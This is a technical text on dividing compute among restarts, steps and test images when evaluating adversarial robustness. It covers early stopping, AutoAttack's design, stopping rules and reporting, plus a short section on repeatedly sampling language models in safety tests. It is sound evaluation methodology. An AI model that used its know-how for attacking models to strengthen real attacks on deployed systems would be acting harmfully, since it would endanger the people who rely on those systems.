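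An attacker can also use queries to run a different attack instead of trying a new starting point. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined white-box minimum-norm attacks under a fixed limit on forward and backward passes. At each step, their method either adds an attack or lengthens a run, whichever brings the largest improvement per extra pass. Some chosen attacks received only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 passes, because longer runs rarely found smaller changes.

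Scionis and colleagues tested the combinations on 13 defenses that they had not used to choose them. With 4,000 passes per image, the ℓ2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. The ℓ1 combination did so on eight defenses with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000, and the ℓ∞ combination reached ten. They could plan the division in advance because they had full results from other models, but an attacker with a few thousand queries and an unfamiliar target has to judge from the run in progress.

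## Dividing a compute budget among restarts, steps and test examples

The cost of an evaluation with a gradient attack is roughly

cost = N × K × S × c,

where N is the number of test images, K the number of restarts, S the number of steps in each run and c the time for one forward and one backward pass on one image. Doubling N, K or S doubles the cost, but the benefits differ. More images reduce sampling error, more steps take each run closer to its peak, and more restarts give the search new chances to begin near a different peak.

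### From steps to GPU hours

A published training speed gives a rough value for c, because training on an image takes one forward and one backward pass, as an attack step does. NVIDIA measured 938 images per second when training ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, on one A100 GPU with 2021 software. At that speed, an attack on 5,000 images with ten restarts of 100 steps, or 5 million steps in total, would take about 89 minutes. The true time should be somewhat shorter, because an attack doesn't need the gradients for the network's weights that training computes.

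Mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, raised the speed to 2,470 images per second. At that speed, the same attack would take 34 minutes. But small gradients round to zero more easily in 16 bits, which can cause gradient masking, so an evaluator who uses mixed precision should check a sample of images at full precision.

CIFAR-10 images are much smaller. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) trained a small network for 40 passes through 50,000 images in 46.3 seconds, or about 43,000 images per second on one A100. At that rate, ten restarts of 100 steps on all 10,000 test images would take just under four minutes. The 180,000 steps per image that MultiTargeted used on a TRADES network would take 11.6 hours, and the 3,200 steps of the attack with output-diversified starts would take 12 minutes. These times grow roughly in proportion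 to the network's arithmetic per image.

### Stopping at the first success

Once a run breaks an image, that image needs no further runs, so most evaluators drop it. With K restarts, an image that each run breaks with probability p takes an average of (1 − (1 − p)ᴷ)/p runs, and an unbreakable image takes all K. The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 images.

| Images | Runs, up to 10 restarts | Runs, up to 100 restarts |
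|---|---|---|
| 400 with p = 0.9 | 444 | 444 |
| 60 with p = 0.1 | 391 | 600 |
| 40 with p = 0.01 | 382 | 2,536 |
| 500 with p = 0 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 6,218 | 53,580 |
| Total without early stopping | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Early stopping saves 38% of the runs with ten restarts and 46% with 100. It can never save more than half in this example, because half of the images never break and so use all their restarts. Those images take 80% of the remaining runs with ten restarts and 93% with 100.

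The evaluator can use the saved runs for more restarts. In the example, 10,000 runs allow ten restarts per image without early stopping and about 17 with it. The extra restarts lower the expected robust accuracy from 55.7% to 54.4%.

*Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) studies the same kind of saving for language models that get several attempts at each mathematics or programming problem. The basic method drops a problem once an answer passes and gives the remaining attempts to the unsolved ones. On one set of programming problems, with an average of eight attempts each, this raised the share that an 8-billion-parameter model solved by 7.4 percentage points compared with an equal split. The equal split needed 3.1 times as many attempts to match that result.

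They also prove that the saving can be much larger in theory. To solve every problem with high probability, their method needs a number of attempts roughly proportional to the sum of 1/p over the problems, while an equal split needs the number of problems times the largest 1/p. But the proof assumes every problem is solvable. In the 1,000-image example, 663 restarts per image give a 95% chance of breaking all 40 images with p = 0.01. Early stopping reduces the work on the 500 breakable images from 331,500 runs to about 5,000, but the 500 unbreakable images take another 331,500 runs either way, so the total only halves.

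One practical drawback of early stopping is that the batch shrinks as attacks succeed, and a GPU works inefficiently on small batches. On an older V100 GPU, NVIDIA measured ResNet-50 classifying 96 images per second one at a time and 1,261 per second in batches of 256. The evaluator can keep the batch full by running several restarts of each surviving image at once, though a few of those runs will be unnecessary.

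Early stopping also skips runs that are needed for the estimators in the section on repeated attempts. As a compromise, the evaluator can complete the first ten restarts on all images and stop early after that. In the example with 100 restarts, this takes 57,363 runs instead of 53,580, or 7% more.

### Discarding images that look hard

Unbreakable images take most of the runs, so an evaluator would save far more compute by recognizing them. Zuo and Zhu faced this problem on a set of mathematics questions that a small model had failed to solve in 16 attempts. Dropping solved questions helped little, because the model could not solve many of the others. A rule that favored questions with more varied answers did significantly better. Unsolvable questions often led to incomplete or badly formatted answers, which varied less.

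For image attacks, the loss at the end of a failed run provides a similar signal. The attack of Liu and colleagues ranks the surviving images by loss and drops those that seem furthest from being misclassified. This is one reason it needed only about a tenth of AutoAttack's iterations.

A discarded image counts as robust, so discarding a breakable one raises the measured accuracy. In the 1,000-image example, an average of 557 images survive ten restarts, and 57 of them are breakable. Another 90 restarts on all the survivors would take about 47,400 runs and break 42 or 43 more images, for a robust accuracy of 51.5%. Discarding half of the survivors first would halve the number of runs. The measured accuracy would then be 51.7% if the ranking is good enough that the discarded half contains only a twentieth of the breakable images, but 53.6% if the ranking is no better than chance.

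A misleading loss surface can make the ranking unreliable. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, every failed run ends near the harmless peak, where the margin loss is −1. An unbreakable image whose loss peaks at −0.5 would rank as the easier target, so the evaluator might discard the breakable one. Discarding images is therefore most dangerous when a defense distorts the loss.

To check the ranking, the evaluator can run the full attack on a random sample of the discarded images. If the evaluator discarded 280 images and the attack breaks none of a sample of 50, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most 14 of the 280 are breakable. On a test set of 1,000, those 14 images could still lower robust accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

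Choosing at random which survivors get more restarts avoids the bias. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images has the same mixture of p. After ten restarts, about 5,570 images remain. The evaluator gives 90 more restarts to a random 500 of them, and about 7.6% break. Applying that share to all the survivors gives an estimated robust accuracy of 51.5%, with a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of the 500. The extra restarts take about 42,500 runs instead of 474,000. However, the estimate is no longer a strict upper bound on the test set's robust accuracy.

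### More images or more restarts

An evaluator with a small budget can also start with fewer images. The next table shows four ways to divide 10,000 runs, without early stopping, for images drawn at random from a large population with the example's mixture of p. The attack cannot bring accuracy below 50%, so the table gives errors relative to that limit. The last column combines the two kinds of error as the square root of the sum of their squares.

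| Images | Restarts | Excess from too few restarts | Standard error from sampling | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 13.4 points | 0.5 points | 13.4 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.7 points | 1.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 250 | 40 | 2.8 points | 3.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | 1.5 points | 5.0 points | 5.2 points |

The best of these divisions uses only 250 images. A single run on the full test set gives a figure more than 13 points too high, and its small standard error does not reflect this bias.

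The balance is different for comparisons between models. If both models are tested on the same images, much of the sampling error cancels. The excess from too few restarts cancels only if the models have similar distributions of p, and the experiments with label smoothing and feature scattering showed that this assumption can fail badly.

### Long runs or many runs

With a fixed number of steps per image, longer runs leave fewer restarts. The best run length depends on how quickly successful runs succeed. Suppose a run's chance of success on one image depends on its length as follows. The last column divides the run length by that chance, which gives the average number of steps per success if every run continues to its full length.

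| Length of run | Chance of success | Steps per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 500 |
| 20 | 10% | 200 |
| 50 | 20% | 250 |
| 100 | 25% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 3,333 |

Runs of 20 steps are the most efficient here, although longer runs succeed more often. *Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* (Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) explains why a single cutoff is best when the distribution of run times is known. A failed run gives no new information about the next, so the cutoff that is best for the first run is also best for every later one.

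The evaluator rarely knows the distribution of the number of steps a run needs to succeed, and it differs between images. If an image never breaks in fewer than 60 steps, 20-step runs will never succeed on it. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proposed a sequence of run lengths that begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and continues by repeating everything so far and then appending the next power of two. With a unit of 25 steps, the first 15 runs are eight of 25 steps, four of 50, two of 100 and one of 200, so each length receives 200 steps in total. Whatever the distribution, the expected time is at most about a logarithmic factor longer than with the best cutoff, and no method can guarantee better without knowing the distribution.

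Amato and colleagues tested such schedules on programs that plan a robot's path. Restarts made planning several times faster on some tasks where run times varied widely, but did not help where run times were stable. For PGD, this suggests trying a mixture of run lengths when the attack succeeds on some images only late in a run. However, Auto-PGD sets its step sizes according to the planned length of the run, so the first 25 steps of a 100-step run are not equivalent to a 25-step run. The evaluator therefore has to choose the length in advance.

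A search can also start several runs at once and continue only the promising ones. Successive halving gives every run a few steps, drops the worse half, gives the rest more steps and repeats. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, study this method for choosing the settings of a learning algorithm. They point out that the user must still choose between many short trials and a few long ones, and that the right choice depends on how soon good trials look better than bad ones. Their algorithm, also called Hyperband, therefore tries several ways of dividing the same budget.

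In the one-dimensional example, a run from δ = −3 begins with a loss of −1.33, and a run from δ = 3 begins with a loss of −2. If the evaluator immediately drops the run with the lower loss, only the run that leads to the harmless peak survives. After two steps, the run from δ = 3 has reached a loss of 0, while the other can never exceed −1, so halving at that point keeps the right run.

*Efficient Multi-Start Strategies for Local Search Algorithms* (György and Kocsis, 2014) describes a method that avoids dropping runs permanently. At each stage, it gives more steps to every run that could still turn out best under some assumed speed of convergence. György and Kocsis prove that it needs at most about the square of the number of evaluations used by a search started near the true optimum, and in their experiments the overhead was only logarithmic. Liu and colleagues' method compares different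 images and can wrongly discard a whole image, but both of these approaches compare runs on the same image, so a mistake loses only one starting point.

### Why AutoAttack uses few repeated starts

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack suite divides its compute among different losses, target classes and search methods. Its standard version for CIFAR-10 runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

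| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy | 1 | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD on a scaled margin, with a different target class in each run | 9 | 100 steps |
| FAB, with a different target class in each run | 9 | 100 steps |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

An image that survives all four attacks goes through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 forward passes. The average per image is lower because an image is dropped once an attack succeeds on it. If a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, the Square Attack uses more than half of the compute spent on a surviving image. It is mainly a safeguard against models whose gradients are useless, and no number of restarts of the other three attacks would replace it.

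This division makes sense because an image that survives one run of an attack is likely to have a low p for that attack. If p is 0.01, nine more restarts have an 8.6% chance of breaking the image. A single run of a different attack is better if it has more than an 8.6% chance of breaking that image, even if it is weaker on the test set as a whole. The tests of GAMA are consistent with this, since changing the loss lowered accuracy far more than four extra restarts did.

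A fixed suite of attacks also makes results comparable. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on every model and can list a lower robust accuracy if a stronger attack produces one. Listing the lower figure matters because AutoAttack omits some techniques, such as output-diversified starts.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

Attacks with the same number of restarts or steps can use different amounts of compute. Output-diversified starts add steps to each run, and a FAB step can take far more compute than a PGD step. *AttackBench* therefore counts forward and backward passes and gives every attack the same limit. This count doesn't depend on the GPU or the efficiency of the code, but it excludes computation outside the network.

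In *COCO*, a platform for testing optimization methods, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) distinguish two ways to compare methods using evaluation counts. A fixed-budget comparison gives each method the same number of evaluations and compares the results. A fixed-target comparison sets a target result and counts the evaluations each method needs to reach it. They prefer fixed targets because "seven times faster" has a clear meaning, whereas a difference in results can be hard to interpret. On the TRADES network, for example, the tuned attack with output-diversified starts matched MultiTargeted's accuracy in about 1/56 of the steps.

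COCO also provides a fair way to count the steps used by failed runs. Suppose that an attack breaks an image in a fifth of its runs, and that successful runs take 30 steps on average and failed runs take 100. On average, four runs fail before one succeeds, so each success takes an expected 4 × 100 + 30 = 430 steps. A second attack that succeeds in half of its runs, with 150 steps per success and 200 per failure, takes an expected 350 steps and is the better choice. *COCO* (2016), the general description of the platform, notes that independent restarts raise a method's success rate but generally leave this kind of assessment unchanged, because the additional successes require more steps.

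The calculation requires at least one success. It also assumes that all the runs come from the same distribution, so the evaluator should do it separately for each image, because pooling easy and hard images would mix very different values of p. A new defense has no known target accuracy, so the evaluator needs a fixed budget or a stopping rule to determine when to end the attack.

### Fixed budgets and stopping rules

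A common informal rule is to stop when several restarts in a row break no new images, but this can end the search much too early. In the 1,000-image example, restarts 41 to 45 have an 18% chance of breaking no new images. If that happens, about 27 breakable images remain on average, so robust accuracy is still 2.7 points above its limit.

Q₁/n, from the section on repeated attempts, estimates the expected gain from another restart more precisely. If that gain is small, or the restart curve is flat, repeating the same attack is a poor use of compute, but many breakable images may still remain.

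Researchers have developed more formal rules for other problems that depend on the starting point. One is k-means clustering, which divides data into groups and can end in a poor local optimum. Cordeiro de Amorim (2026), in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, proposes stopping when the estimated chance that another run would improve on the best result falls below a limit. The rule takes the smallest of three estimates:

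- the share of runs whose result has appeared only once, which estimates the chance of a result not seen before;
- 1/r after r runs, because each of r independent runs has the same chance of being the best;
- an estimate that falls as more runs agree on the best result.

On 34 datasets, one stopping rule used a median of 32 restarts, and its median result was within 0.002% of the best one found. An older rule by Hart stopped after a median of seven restarts, with a gap of 0.061%. A third rule fixed the number at 299 in advance and had almost no gap. The same formula gives 299 restarts for a 95% chance of success when each restart has a 0.01 probability of succeeding.

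A rule like this would be unsafe for attacks. In clustering, a result within 0.002% of the best is almost as good, but an attack that nearly causes an error has still failed. With the settings above, the 1/r estimate also ends the search by the 40th restart. If an evaluator applied the rule separately to each image in the 1,000-image example, it would miss at least 27 breakable images on average.

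Agreement between runs also doesn't reliably show that the search has succeeded when the loss is misleading. Suppose that 99% of runs on an image end at the same peak of the loss without fooling the model, and 1% find an adversarial example. There is then a 94% chance that the first six runs all end at that peak, and the rule would stop the search there.

Stopping rules are therefore more useful for deciding when to change the attack than when to trust the result. When Q₁/n becomes small, the evaluator can try a new loss, a new kind of start or a gradient-free search on the examples that have not yet been broken. For comparisons between models, a fixed budget is simpler. It also avoids giving a model an easier test because its accuracy under attack fell slowly and steadily and the curve looked flat early on.

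### Repeated sampling from language models

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to an acceptable response one time and a harmful one the next. Safety evaluators therefore have to divide their compute between testing more prompts and sampling more responses to each. If a prompt leads to a harmful response 1% of the time, sampling one response will almost always miss it, while sampling 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Like image attacks with different numbers of restarts, evaluations that sample different numbers of responses per prompt are not comparable.

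More samples also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly marks one harmless response in 1,000 as harmful, it has about a 9.5% chance of doing so at least once in 100 harmless responses. Zuo and Zhu's theory assumes accurate grading, and they graded their hardest mathematics questions against the known correct answers because a learned grader was less reliable there. Safety tests often have no answer key, so evaluators should recheck apparent failures and report both the number of responses per prompt and the rate of harmful ones.

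### What to report

A single robust accuracy figure doesn't show how much computing was used to measure it, and which of two models ranks higher can depend on that amount. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, found the same problem in the search for good training settings. When classifying the sentiment of film reviews, a simple classifier did better than a neural network when each had fewer than ten trials, but the network did better with more. They recommend reporting the expected best result as a function of the number of trials. They checked 50 language-processing papers from 2018 and found that only 10% gave the number of trials and 14% the search method.

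The restart curve R(K) is the equivalent for attacks. Dodge and colleagues' estimator raises the observed share of trials below each score to the power of the number of trials, as in the 0.7⁵ calculation in the section on repeated attempts. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that this estimator is biased and derived an unbiased one. But when Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. For attacks, the unbiased estimator is preferable when the level of robustness matters, because the bias makes the model look more robust than it is.

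Readers can sometimes compare two published results that used the same attack with different budgets. If model A keeps 52% accuracy after 100 restarts and model B keeps 50% after five on the same images, A is more robust to that attack, because more restarts cannot raise B's accuracy. If A had received five restarts and B 100, the results would not show which model is more robust, because more restarts could lower A's accuracy below B's.

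A complete report of an evaluation with restarts should give:

- the number of test images and how the evaluator chose them;
- the number of restarts, the steps per run, the step size and the loss, along with the total forward and backward passes per image;
- the distribution of the starting points, including any clipping and any preliminary steps;
- the random seeds, and whether all images shared the same noise;
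- whether one success in any run counted against an image, and whether the evaluator rechecked successes on a randomized model;
- any early stopping, discarding of images or stopping rule;
- robust accuracy after several numbers of restarts, and how many images exactly one run broke.

For the 1,000-image example, the last item might read: "Robust accuracy was 63.4%, 55.7% and 51.5% after 1, 10 and 100 restarts, and the attack broke 27 images in exactly one of the first ten restarts." Readers can tell from these four numbers, but not from the 55.7% alone, that ten restarts were too few. Publishing the result of every run for every image takes little space, and lets other researchers calculate the whole curve and combine the results with those of their own attacks.
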